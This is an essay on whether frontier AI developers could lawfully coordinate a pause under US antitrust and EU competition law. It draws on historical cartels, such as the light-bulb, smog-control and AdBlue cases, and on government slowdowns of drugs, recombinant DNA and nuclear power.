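# Slowing AI by restricting competition: what history and competition law say

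## What competition law forbids, and four ways to slow a technology

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, is meant to keep businesses competing with one another. An agreement among rivals to make or sell less is one of the most serious offences under it. Since the late 2010s, researchers and executives in artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed an agreement of this kind, in which the companies with the most capable models would stop or slow development together while methods for controlling those models catch up. The motive is to prevent a catastrophe, but competitors would still be promising each other to hold back products. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, concludes that under current US law a developer's lawyers may have good reason to advise against such an agreement.

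Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models of the day. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. SpaceX, which owns xAI, and Meta train competing ones. Chinese developers publish the best models that anyone can download, which are some months behind the strongest. A pause is a halt to training or releasing more capable models, for a set time or until some condition is met. In a slowdown, models keep improving, but more slowly.

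### Four routes to a slowdown

A city can end up with fewer taxis in four ways. A driver can decide not to work on Sundays. The drivers can agree that half of them will stay home. The city can require every taxi to pass a brake inspection and ban those that fail. Or the city can issue a fixed number of taxi licences, which keeps newcomers out even if their brakes are good. A garage with the city's only fuel pump could have a similar effect by serving only one taxi firm.

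A unilateral pause, the AI equivalent of the Sunday off, is one that a single developer decides on alone. In a coordinated pause, several developers stop under a shared commitment. A safety rule, like the brake inspection, is a binding public requirement that is tied to a hazard and that any firm able to meet it can satisfy. A market-restricting measure, like the fixed number of licences, limits who may compete, how much they may produce, or who can get the chips and computing power that training requires. A safety rule can also restrict the market in practice. For example, a brake inspection that costs a million dollars per cab would effectively cap the number of taxis.

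The legal risk of each route has little to do with how well it would work. A unilateral pause is the safest legally, but Felstead reports that Anthropic expects it would mainly change which company is ahead. A statute ordering every developer to stop would also raise little antitrust difficulty, since obeying the law is not a conspiracy, but Congress has shown no sign of passing one. Competitors could agree to slow down without waiting for Congress, though this route carries the most legal risk.

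### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The main American competition statute is the *Sherman Act* of 1890. Section 1 outlaws every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" that restrains trade among the states or with foreign nations. A violation is a felony, punishable by a fine of up to $100 million for a corporation, and by up to $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, says in its guide to the statutes that prosecutors typically reserve criminal charges for intentional and clear violations, such as price fixing. An openly announced pause would therefore be more likely to lead to a civil suit than an indictment, although the act allows either.

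In a Section 1 case, a court must decide whether the firms made an agreement, whether it restrains trade, and whether the restraint is unreasonable. Restraint of trade is usually easy to show, because almost any contract limits what someone can do. The FTC gives the example of two people who form a partnership and so stop competing with each other. A ban on every restraint would outlaw partnerships, so the Supreme Court long ago read the statute as banning only unreasonable restraints.

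### Agreement, or rivals who copy each other

If one petrol station raises its price and the station across the road follows, the two have made no agreement, even though drivers pay as if they had. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated in *Bell Atlantic Corporation v. Twombly* (2007) that it is "not in itself unlawful".

That case concerned the regional telephone companies created by the breakup of AT&T. Subscribers alleged that the companies had conspired to keep newcomers out and to stay out of each other's territories. They pointed to the companies' similar behaviour, and to a chief executive's remark that entering a neighbour's territory might bring in quick money but that this "doesn't make it right". The trial judge found that each company's own interests explained its behaviour, and dismissed the suit. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the complaint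 should fail. Plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an earlier agreement, and to win they need evidence that tends to rule out independent action. The agreement can be tacit, however.

A frontier developer may therefore delay a model, explain why publicly, and hope that others do the same. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) sees little antitrust risk in pauses that each developer really decides on for itself, even under public pressure. The risk grows as developers commit themselves more firmly. For example, each developer might sign a separate contract with the same outside auditor, agreeing to stop certain work when any company's model fails the auditor's tests. Although no developer would have signed anything with a rival, one company's failed test would cut another company's output, and Felstead thinks the arrangement may function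 like a coordinated restraint.

Firm promises, duties to notify, verification and penalties for defectors would make a pause hold, but Felstead points out that a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Once a plaintiff has shown an agreement, the court has to choose a test. Under the per se rule, the court condemns the agreement without hearing any justification. In *Ohio v. American Express Co.* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court confined this rule to a small group of restraints, typically between direct competitors, that "always or almost always tend to restrict competition and decrease output".

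Courts judge other agreements under the rule of reason, which means studying the market and the agreement's actual effect on it. The plaintiff must first prove a substantial harm to competition that hurts consumers. The defendants must then show some benefit to competition, such as a better or cheaper product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could reasonably have achieved the benefit in a less restrictive way. The choice of test matters a great deal because plaintiffs often fail at the first step of the rule of reason. In the *American Express* case, government plaintiffs proved that the company's contract terms had raised fees for shops, but they lost because they had not shown harm across the credit-card market as a whole, including cardholders.

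Output restrictions, which are agreements among competitors to make, develop or sell less, ordinarily fall under the per se rule. When rivals hold back supply together, buyers bid for what remains, so a cap on quantity raises prices just as price fixing does. The standard example is the U.S. Supreme Court case *NCAA v. Board of Regents of Univ. of Okla.* (1984), which concerned college football. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), through which American colleges regulate their sports, capped the number of games on television and allowed no college more than six appearances in two years. When a group of colleges negotiated a more generous contract with another network, the association threatened to discipline any that took part. The trial judge called the scheme a "classic cartel", with production limits and a means of punishing members who exceeded them.

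The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless declined to apply the per se rule. Colleges must agree on some things, such as the size of the field, to have a game to sell, so the justices considered the association's reasons, but they still ruled against it. Its main defence was that television drew spectators away from stadiums. The justices answered that a football association may not protect ticket sales from competition on the assumption that live games cannot attract a crowd otherwise.

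It is uncertain whether a court would condemn an AI pause under the per se rule. The best argument against doing so comes from *National Collegiate Athletic Assn. v. Alston* (2021), in which the U.S. Supreme Court told courts not to condemn a type of restraint summarily until they have "considerable experience" with it. Judges have no such experience with AI pauses. Felstead finds the same argument in *Board of Regents*, but that reading is hard to sustain. The justices said in that case that they did not base their decision on inexperience, and added in a footnote that price and output restrictions are generally dangerous enough to condemn without studying the particular industry. A plaintiff would argue that an agreement to produce less is a very old kind of restraint, even though AI is a new industry.

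The football exception does not fit well either, because developers do not need to agree on anything to build their models. They might argue that a pause does not reduce output, since every current model stays on sale. But Felstead counts limits on development as output restrictions too, and customers would lose the better model they would have had next year. He thinks developers would have at least an arguable case for the rule of reason if an independent auditor used objective tests that left nobody any discretion.

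Even then, the developers would have to justify the pause by showing that it makes the market work better. Judges applying the rule of reason do not weigh competition against other social goods. In 1978, for example, the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding on the grounds that it protected public safety. Felstead leaves open that a court might be more lenient about a pause in AI development, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction.

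### Monopolisation

Under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, a single company commits an offence if it monopolises a market or attempts to, even without an agreement with another company. A company may lawfully grow large or win customers with a better product, but it may not gain or keep dominance by shutting rivals out. Section 2 is therefore the part of the act that bears most directly on inputs. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company as having a near monopoly in advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML has almost sole control of a type of machine essential for making them. A dominant supplier that withheld chips from all but one developer would slow the rest and risk a Section 2 suit. *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?* (Berin, Suzor and Cerione) describes a class action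 filed in October 2025, in which customers alleged that an exclusive cloud contract between Microsoft and OpenAI had restricted computing power, raised the price of ChatGPT and made it worse. The Sherman Act does not apply to the federal government, which can ration chips by law where a dominant supplier would risk a suit for doing so.

### Article 101 in the European Union

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies, decisions by their associations and "concerted practices" if these may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. A concerted practice is coordination that stops short of an agreement. It can include rivals telling each other their plans and then acting on what they hear, so companies have somewhat less room than in the United States to signal their plans and follow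 each other's lead. The treaty's examples of what it prohibits include limits on "technical development", which almost settles whether the ban covers an agreement to halt research, whereas an American court would have to decide whether halting research counts as cutting output.

On the other hand, Article 101(3) contains a written exception, which Section 1 lacks. Companies that rely on it must prove all four of its conditions:

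1. The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the resulting benefit.
3. Each restriction is indispensable to achieving that benefit.
4. The agreement does not allow the companies to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

Developers could argue that a safer model is a form of technical progress and that its users share in the benefit. The fourth condition looks harder to meet, because a pause works best when every leading developer joins, and the more of them join, the less competition remains in new models. The United Kingdom has kept a nearly identical prohibition and exception in its Competition Act 1998.

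### Who can bring a case

In the United States, the Justice Department and the FTC share civil enforcement, but only the Justice Department can prosecute crimes. The FTC acts under its own statute, which covers anything that violates the Sherman Act. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or under their states' own antitrust laws. Businesses and individuals can also sue, and the FTC says they bring most antitrust suits. Private plaintiffs filed 844 cases in federal courts in 2014, according to a US government submission published by the FTC. A plaintiff who wins collects three times the loss (treble damages) and can also obtain a court order to stop the conduct.

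The European Commission investigates suspected violations and can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. National authorities and courts in the European Union also apply Article 101. Private claimants can recover what they lost, rather than three times that amount, as in the United States.

A friendly administration in Washington cannot make a pause legally safe, because it cannot block private suits. The Justice Department can tell companies that it does not intend to challenge their plan, but the Sherman Act still applies, and customers and state attorneys general can still sue. Felstead expects a developer's general counsel to weigh the risk of years of litigation, treble damages and follow-on class actions, however likely the company is to win in the end.

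Damages can be large even when each loss is small. A subscriber who overpays by $5 a month has no reason to hire a lawyer, but 50 million such subscribers in one class action would have lost $3 billion over a year and could claim triple that, $9 billion. In *Twombly*, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that the expense of exchanging evidence before trial pushes defendants to settle even "anemic" claims. It cited a report that this exchange can account for 90 percent of the cost of a case. Chatbot subscribers sued four frontier developers in September 2026 over their leaders' public support for a slowdown, when no government had brought a case. Congress could remove the legal risk by ordering a halt or by exempting an agreed halt from the antitrust laws.

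## Companies that held back a technology, 1924 to 2021

Judges condemn agreements to produce less because they expect such agreements to work. Holding back a technology is harder than fixing a price, since each company has to give up a chance to get ahead, and companies can't easily monitor each other's research. Three groups of companies have nevertheless done it and left court or regulatory records: light-bulb makers between the world wars, American carmakers in the 1950s and 1960s, and German carmakers from 2009 to 2014. They acted for profit rather than to prevent a catastrophe, so their agreements are better evidence of whether companies keep such agreements than of whether one meant to prevent harm would do good.

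### The light-bulb cartel

In December 1924, the leading lamp makers of Germany, the Netherlands, France, Britain, Japan and several other countries signed an agreement in Zurich that divided the market outside the United States and Canada. They ran it through a Swiss company, Phoebus. General Electric (GE), which dominated the American market, did not sign. But Judge Forman (1949), in *United States v. General Electric Co.*, found that GE's international subsidiary had brought about the cartel so that foreign makers would have comfortable markets at home and stay out of the American one.

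Each member received a share of the sales in each territory and paid a penalty for exceeding it. A tribunal settled disputes. Members exchanged technical information and promised not to help any lamp maker outside the agreement. Most of this was ordinary for a cartel. But by 1925 Phoebus had also limited the life of a household bulb to 1,000 hours, down from the 1,500 to 2,000 that had been common, according to EC&M's *Lightbulb Cartel a Dark Spot in Lighting History*.

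The historian Markus Krajewski found correspondence showing how the cartel enforced the limit. The blog post *The Light Bulb Cartel and Planned Obsolescence* (Conversable Economist, 2014) reproduces much of his account. Every factory had to send samples regularly to a laboratory in Switzerland, and paid a fine if its bulbs lasted longer or shorter than the standard. Allen (2017) describes a 1929 table listing the fines, in Swiss francs, that members owed for exceeding the permitted hours.

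Some members cheated by selling bulbs built for a higher voltage than the customer's mains, because a filament run below its intended voltage burns cooler and lasts longer. The cartel discovered this from its own voltage statistics, and Anton Philips, the head of the Dutch company Philips, complained to a GE executive that members must not "sink back into the same mire". The average life of a standard bulb fell by a third, from 1,800 hours in 1926 to 1,205 hours in 1933–34, but after years of tests and fines it was still a fifth above the limit.

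Whether this held back a technology is disputed. A hotter filament gives more light per unit of electricity but fails sooner. Over 1,000 hours, a 60-watt bulb uses 60 kilowatt-hours, which cost $2.40 at four cents per kilowatt-hour. By 1942, GE sold the bulb for 10 cents. A bulb that gave the same light with 5 percent less electricity would therefore save its owner 12 cents, more than the price of a replacement. GE made a similar calculation at its trial, comparing two 100-watt lamps built to last 750 hours with one built to last 1,500.

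Britain's Monopolies and Restrictive Practices Commission accepted this reasoning in 1951 and dismissed the charge of planned obsolescence as "misconceived". But it also found that about 60 percent of British lamps came from members of an association that restricted competition (Hansard, 1951). According to Lamptech, a website on the history of lighting, later British standards committees, which included government departments and large users, reviewed the costs and kept the 1,000-hour lamp life each time.

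The companies' motives look harder to defend than their engineering. Krajewski notes that they looked for ways to shorten a bulb's life and did not try to develop a bulb that was both brighter and longer-lasting. In the early 1930s, GE staff estimated that making torch bulbs last for one battery instead of two would raise sales by about 60 percent. GE argued that the new bulb would also be brighter, but Forman concluded that GE's main concern had been profit. Bright's *The Electric-Lamp Industry* (1949) reports that GE refused to list ordinary bulbs rated above 1,000 hours, though railways and utilities could have them made to order. A householder with a lamp on a high ceiling might well have paid for a longer-lasting bulb but was seldom offered one.

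Phoebus chose one point on a known trade-off and kept its members close to it for about a decade. It did not stop lamps from improving. GE's 60-watt bulb gave 11.1 lumens (a unit of light) per watt in 1927 and 14 in 1942, and its price fell from 45 cents in 1922 to 10 cents in 1942.

Companies outside the cartel also limited what it could do. Sweden's cooperative union opened its own bulb factory, Luma, in Stockholm in 1930. By 1935 Luma was making 4.2 million lamps a year, a third of Swedish production, according to Aura Light's *A story from LUMA to LED*. Cheap Japanese lamps were also a problem for the cartel. Tokyo Electric had signed the agreement, but in 1937 an executive at an American lamp company described Japan as the only foreign country he knew of that the cartel did not control.

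Bright describes a similar upset inside the United States. In 1935 Philips developed a better photographic flashbulb, which used wire instead of foil. It offered licences to GE and to Westinghouse, the second-largest American maker, but both refused. GE already controlled the patent on the foil type, and a new bulb would have competed with its own. A much smaller company, Wabash, took the licence in 1936, was selling the bulb by the end of that year, and supplied about three-quarters of the American market by 1940. GE then had to bring out a wire bulb too.

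The cartel weakened before any court ruled against it. In a passage quoted in Electronic Design's *Now It Comes to Light* (2014), Krajewski relates that sales fell by more than 20 percent between 1930 and 1933, GE's basic patents were expiring, and members quarrelled. The outbreak of war ended the 1924 agreement in 1939. In 1949 Forman ruled that GE had unlawfully monopolised the American lamp industry, and treated its power to decide how long a bulb should last as "an attribute of monopoly". In 1953 he ordered GE to open its lamp patents to everyone. Time's *Government: Lights Out* called this a first in a contested antitrust case.

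### American carmakers and smog

A device that cleans car exhaust raises the price of the car, and most of the benefit goes to people who did not buy it. A carmaker that fitted one in the 1950s could expect few extra sales. But each company had reason to fear that a rival would prove a device worked, because regulators could then require all of them to install it.

In January 1969 the US Justice Department filed a civil suit against General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to delay pollution controls. The complaint named seven smaller manufacturers as co-conspirators. The government had previously encouraged the industry to work together on the problem, as Time noted in *Autos: Cooperation or Conspiracy*.

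The alleged agreement covered research, development, manufacture and installation, as well as the purchase of outsiders' patents, according to the court's summary in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association* (1969). It centred on a 1955 cross-licensing agreement that let the companies use one another's pollution-control patents without paying royalties. Such sharing spreads a good device quickly, but it also means that a company that spends heavily on research gets no lead over those that spend nothing. The department alleged that the carmakers also agreed on when to announce and install equipment. They needed no testing laboratory or fines to enforce the agreement, because no company could secretly sell thousands of cars with a new device.

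The complaint alleged that in 1961 the companies could have fitted a simple valve, which returns fumes from the crankcase to the engine, to their 1962 models nationwide, but agreed to wait until the 1963 models. In 1964 they told California that exhaust controls would not be ready before the 1967 models. That June the state approved four devices from independent manufacturers, which under state law made exhaust controls compulsory on 1966 models. Once companies outside the agreement had a product to sell and the state required controls, the carmakers managed to install their own systems a year earlier than they had said was possible.

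These allegations never went to trial. After eight months of negotiation, the parties settled through a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides accept. The companies paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association* (1982), the decree prohibited them from sharing confidential information about emission technology and from taking joint positions before regulators on emission and safety standards. In 1981 the Justice Department and the companies wanted parts of the decree to lapse, but the judge withdrew his approval because they had skipped the required public procedure. The court modified the decree the following year.

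Several states also took the alleged conspiracy to the U.S. Supreme Court, which sent them to the lower courts in 1972. In the combined litigation that followed, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973), the plaintiffs conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay. According to Pop History Dig, a popular history site, the alleged agreement lasted sixteen years, but the postponements with known dates were about a year each.

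### German carmakers and diesel exhaust

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. Carmakers can remove most of them by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust. More thorough cleaning uses more AdBlue, so the car needs either a bigger tank, which takes up space, or more frequent refills, which annoy drivers. A carmaker might accept either drawback to advertise a cleaner car than its competitors'.

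BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, agreed not to compete in this way. They held regular technical meetings between June 2009 and October 2014, according to JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen* (2021). At these meetings they agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks and the distance a car should travel between refills, and shared estimates of how much of the fluid their cars would use. Once each company knew its rivals' tank sizes, it could be fairly sure that none was about to launch a much cleaner car, so the agreement didn't need formal penalties.

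The European Commission ruled in July 2021 that this was a cartel. It objected that the companies had colluded on technical development, according to the press release that CleanTechnica reprinted as *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*. Margrethe Vestager, then the commissioner for competition, said they had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required and had avoided competing to use it fully. The Commission did not accuse them of breaking the emission limits together, and it found no evidence that they had coordinated on the illegal software behind Volkswagen's separate diesel scandal.

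Article 101 expressly mentions technical development, and the Commission could rely on that. Companies compete on quality as well as price, and exhaust cleaner than the law requires is a form of quality. The Commission treated the agreement as a restriction "by object", meaning one so plainly harmful to competition that an authority need not prove its effects. The Commission therefore never had to estimate how much cleaner the cars would otherwise have been, and the size of the delay is unknown. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* identifies the decision as the first cartel ban based only on a restriction of technical development.

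Volkswagen was fined €502 million and BMW about €373 million, according to La Prensa Latina's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules*. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission also reduced every fine by 20 percent because this kind of case was new, according to Kramer Levin's *Car emissions case*. The Commission told the companies that some of their cooperation had been acceptable, including common standards for the AdBlue filler neck and joint work on dosing software.

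The emission limit was a safety rule meant to set a minimum standard for every carmaker, but these companies used it as a maximum. AI developers could treat a safety rule the same way by agreeing to do only what a mandatory test requires. Each would save money without putting itself at a disadvantage to the others.

### What economists expect from less competition

Kenneth Arrow explained in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) why a secure monopolist may be slow to innovate. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year from the only product in a market. A better product would earn $130 million a year and make the old one worthless, but developing it would cost the equivalent of $50 million a year. An outsider would develop it and gain $80 million a year after that cost. The monopolist would not, because it would lose the $100 million it already earns and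 so gain only $30 million in revenue, less than the cost of development. Economists call this the replacement effect.

GE refused the wire flashbulb, then changed its mind when Wabash was taking its customers. Both decisions fit Arrow's account. A coordinated pause would put several AI developers in a position like the monopolist's. Each already sells a model, and much of what it earned from the next one would come from its existing customers. Competition forces it to release the new model anyway, and an agreement to wait would remove that pressure.

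Richard Gilbert and David Newbery gave the main reply to Arrow in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982). Arrow's monopolist faced no threat of entry. Suppose instead that an entrant will patent the better product if the monopolist does not, and that the old product keeps some of its customers. If the entrant gets the patent, competition lowers prices, and the entrant earns $60 million a year while the old monopolist earns $30 million. If the monopolist patents the product first, it earns $130 million a year. The patent is therefore worth $100 million a year to the monopolist and only $60 million to the entrant. The monopolist values it more because a monopoly normally earns more than two competitors combined.

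An incumbent may buy the patent and leave it unused, so customers don't necessarily get the better product. If switching production would force the incumbent to scrap equipment worth $40 million a year, it would earn $90 million from the new product, compared with $100 million from the old one. It would still pay up to $70 million for the patent, because a competitor with the invention would cut its earnings from $100 million to $30 million. In 1983, Jennifer Reinganum pointed out that when nobody knows who will succeed or when, an incumbent may again invest less than a challenger in a breakthrough, because it keeps earning its old profits while it waits.

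Philippe Aghion and co-authors combined the two tendencies in *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005). In their model each industry has two companies, which are either level or one step apart in technology. Say a leader earns $10 million a year and a laggard nothing. Two level companies earn $5 million each if they collude perfectly and perhaps $1 million each if they compete hard. Competition then raises a level company's reward for pulling ahead from $5 million to $9 million, which encourages innovation, but it lowers a laggard's reward for catching up from $5 million to $1 million, which discourages it.

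As competition increases, innovation rises and then falls, in the shape of an upside-down U. When competition is weak, evenly matched companies have little reason to pull ahead, so most industries stay evenly matched, and more competition leads them to innovate more. When competition is fierce, one company soon pulls ahead, so most industries have a leader and a discouraged laggard, and more competition reduces innovation.

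Aghion and co-authors found this shape in data on 311 British companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured competition by profit margins and innovation by patents, giving more weight to patents that later inventors cited often. Since a successful invention can raise margins, they also used changes in competition caused by government policy, such as privatisation and the European single market. The curve may not hold everywhere. In 2013, Aamir Rafique Hashmi found that more competition went with slightly less innovation in American data.

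Frontier AI developers are close together, so they resemble the level companies in the model more than a leader and a laggard. If the model describes them well, an agreement among them would slow them down. It could also encourage companies further behind to try to catch up, because catching up with colluding leaders is more profitable than catching up with leaders in a price war.

### The Bell patents and the drug takeovers

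Two studies measured what happened when a dominant company lost or gained control over inventions. The first concerns the Bell System, the AT&T-owned group that provided most American telephone service and ran the laboratory where the transistor was invented. The government sued in 1949, alleging that Bell had shut competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree that left Bell intact but made it license its roughly 7,800 existing patents without royalties.

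In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler, Markus Nagler and Monika Schnitzer compared each Bell patent with others of the same age and technical field that inventors had cited equally often before the suit, to estimate the decree's effect on later citations. In the five years after the decree, other companies' citations of the Bell patents rose by about 17 percent relative to the comparison group. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase.

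The increase came entirely from fields outside telecommunications. Inventors could also use the telephone patents for free, but Bell still ran the telephone network and bought its equipment from its own subsidiary, so a newcomer with a better switch had almost nobody to sell it to. Citations are an imperfect measure of progress, but the contrast between fields is hard to explain unless Bell's control of patents had slowed other inventors, and its control of the telephone market kept slowing them there after the patents were free.

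A company can also buy an invention in order to stop it. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma called such purchases "killer acquisitions" in a 2021 article of that name. They followed more than 16,000 drug projects at over 4,000 companies. They compared takeovers in which the buyer already had a drug for the same disease that worked by the same mechanism with takeovers in which it did not. This comparison separates the effect of wanting to protect an existing drug from the general disruption of changing owners.

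Projects that overlapped with the buyer's own drugs were 23.4 percent less likely to continue in development than other acquired projects. The gap was widest where the buyer faced few competitors and its patents were far from expiring, as Arrow's reasoning predicts, because those buyers had the most profit to protect. The researchers looked for innocent explanations, such as buyers moving the scientists or the technology to other projects, and found little support for them. They estimated that 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions. Such deals clustered just below the size at which companies must report a merger to the antitrust authorities.

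Even so, more than nine in ten of the acquisitions were not of this kind. A buyer can end one threatening project, but to hold back a whole class of drug it would have to keep buying every new company that tried to develop one. The cost rises as founders learn that the incumbent will pay for a rival product even if it never reaches a patient.

### When private restraint held, and whom it served

Each of the three agreements was among a few companies that held most of the market they cared about. Phoebus had the most signatories, but large national groups dominated it. The defendants in the smog case were four companies and a trade association, and the German cartel consisted of three corporate groups. With so few members, each could see that if it defected, the others would too.

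Members could also check one another's compliance by testing products. A laboratory could burn a bulb until it failed, and a competitor could buy a car and measure its tank. Research was harder to observe, and the companies mostly controlled what went on sale and when, rather than trying to monitor research. A pause on releasing AI models would be similarly easy to check, but a pause on training them would require members to know what was happening inside one another's data centres.

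Companies outside these agreements mattered only when they could profit from what the members withheld. Luma and Wabash could sell bulbs directly to customers, but the independent makers of exhaust devices had no customers until California's law created them. Other carmakers sold diesels in Europe throughout the German cartel, but few buyers asked for exhaust cleaner than the law required, so those carmakers had little to gain by offering it. Customers pay for more capable AI models, so a developer outside a pact, in China or elsewhere, would have much the same opportunity as Luma and Wabash.

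The measurable effects were modest. Bulbs lasted a third less time, and pollution devices arrived about a year late. Phoebus's companies sold more bulbs, and the carmakers avoided spending money on equipment that their customers had not asked for, while people who breathed the exhaust were harmed. In both car cases, competitors chose to hold back a safeguard against pollution.

In an AI pause, companies would hold back the product they sell for the benefit of people outside the agreement. Members of the earlier pacts had a reason to stay in because they profited. Developers would have less reason to keep to a pause that cost them money, and if the pause raised their profits, a court would have trouble telling it from a cartel.

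## Governments that slowed a technology, 1962 to 2006

A government doesn't have to make restraint profitable, because it can bar companies that don't comply from selling or building anything. From the 1960s onwards, public authorities slowed new drugs, gene splicing, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and they banned supersonic airliners from flying at full speed over American land. Each time they were responding to a hazard, or to public fear of one, not trying to slow progress for its own sake.

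### Drug approval in the United States

Before 1962, an American company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only that a new drug was safe, and the FDA had at most 180 days to object. That year, Congress removed the deadline and made companies prove that a drug was both safe and effective. It also gave the FDA power over how companies tested drugs on people.

The law began as a competition measure. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver's antitrust subcommittee opened hearings on costly new drugs of doubtful value, many of them minor variants that companies had patented and promoted with exaggerated claims. The bill might have failed without thalidomide, which caused birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, although some doctors had received it for trials.

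Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs that contain a single chemical nobody has sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, he fitted an equation to the years 1948 to 1962:

n = a + bX + cP − kN

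Here n is the number of new drugs in a year, X reflects how many prescriptions pharmacists sold about two years earlier, P reflects what patients spent on doctors at that time, and N is the number of drugs that companies had already introduced. In this model, a bigger market makes companies want more drugs on sale, and each year they close a fraction k of the gap between the number they want and the number they have. Peltzman put k at about two-thirds. If companies wanted 300 drugs on the market and had 240, they would introduce about 40 that year.

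The equation accounts for 80 percent of the variation before 1962. Extended past 1962, it predicts about 41 new drugs a year, about 25 more than companies introduced. Peltzman concluded that the law explained the entire decline.

Fifteen annual observations are thin support for Peltzman's estimate. New drug introductions had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, so the estimate depends on his equation's prediction that they would have recovered without it. Critics suggested that chemists had used up the easier discoveries, or that thalidomide would have made companies more careful whatever the law said.

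Britain is a useful comparison because its chemists faced the same scientific limits and its doctors had also prescribed thalidomide. The United States got 1.13 new drugs for every one in Britain in 1960–61, but 0.52 in 1966–71. That is a fall of 54 percent, compared with the 66 percent loss the equation implies for the same years. Peltzman thought the 54 percent figure too low, because most of Britain's new drugs came from companies with large American sales, which might abandon a drug if American approval cost too much. Even a 54 percent fall is large and hard to explain without the law.

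Patients may be no worse off with fewer drugs if the missing ones would not have worked. Peltzman estimated that patients lost more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, a net loss equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases. He left the law's effect on safety to a longer study. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says policymakers gave such evaluations an "exceedingly chilly reception", and concedes that there is no obvious way to settle whether the FDA approves drugs too readily or too slowly. *Peltzman Revisited* examines the question with newer evidence and finds very large net benefits from the faster approval of vaccines in 2020.

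American patients waited longer for new drugs, but the country's drug companies did not lose their industry to foreign rivals. Swiss and British companies had to pass the same tests to sell in the United States, the largest drug market, so companies gained little by moving abroad.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different species. Some worried that bacteria carrying such genes might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In April 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg met a small group of colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and in July they published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off.

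According to Time's *Doomsday*, they asked for a halt only to experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone complied.

The halt to some recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and voted to replace it with rules that required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments and kept a few kinds off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these rules into detailed guidelines in July 1976. Most recombinant DNA research then depended on federal money, so a scientist who broke the guidelines put future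 grants at risk. When Martin Cline of the University of California tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad in 1980 without permission, the NIH restricted his funding.

The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the committee that oversaw the guidelines, estimates that the whole episode set research back by two or three years at most. He gives this estimate in the foreword to a memoir by Donald Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time. It is an insider's judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits how soon an industry appeared. Genentech, which made drugs with the new technique, was founded in 1976.

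Walters thinks the lack of a clear procedure for revising the 1976 guidelines was a worse fault than their strictness. A proposal to relax a rule could look like an attempt to break it, and members of Congress were considering a new regulatory agency. By early 1979 Maxine Singer, who had helped to organise Asilomar, was complaining that the rules were not loosening fast enough. Fredrickson adds that the restrictions made it harder to find out how dangerous the experiments were.

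The evidence that came in was reassuring. The NIH relaxed the guidelines rapidly in the early 1980s, and by about 1982 it had left most of the remaining oversight to local institutions. Other industrial countries loosened their rules at about the same pace, so researchers had little reason to move, and American laboratories and companies kept their lead.

### Nuclear power in the United States

American nuclear reactors became more expensive as companies gained experience in building them, whereas manufactured goods usually get cheaper. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined the overnight costs (construction costs without interest) of 107 of these reactors. It found that the cost of a plant more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Costs rose even among plants with the same standard reactor.

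Federal regulators had to license every plant, and they could demand changes after construction had started. According to a count cited in Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, the number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Builders sometimes had to tear out finished work. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and regulators' demands increased again. Plants under construction at the time and finished later had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants, and took 2.2 times as long to build.

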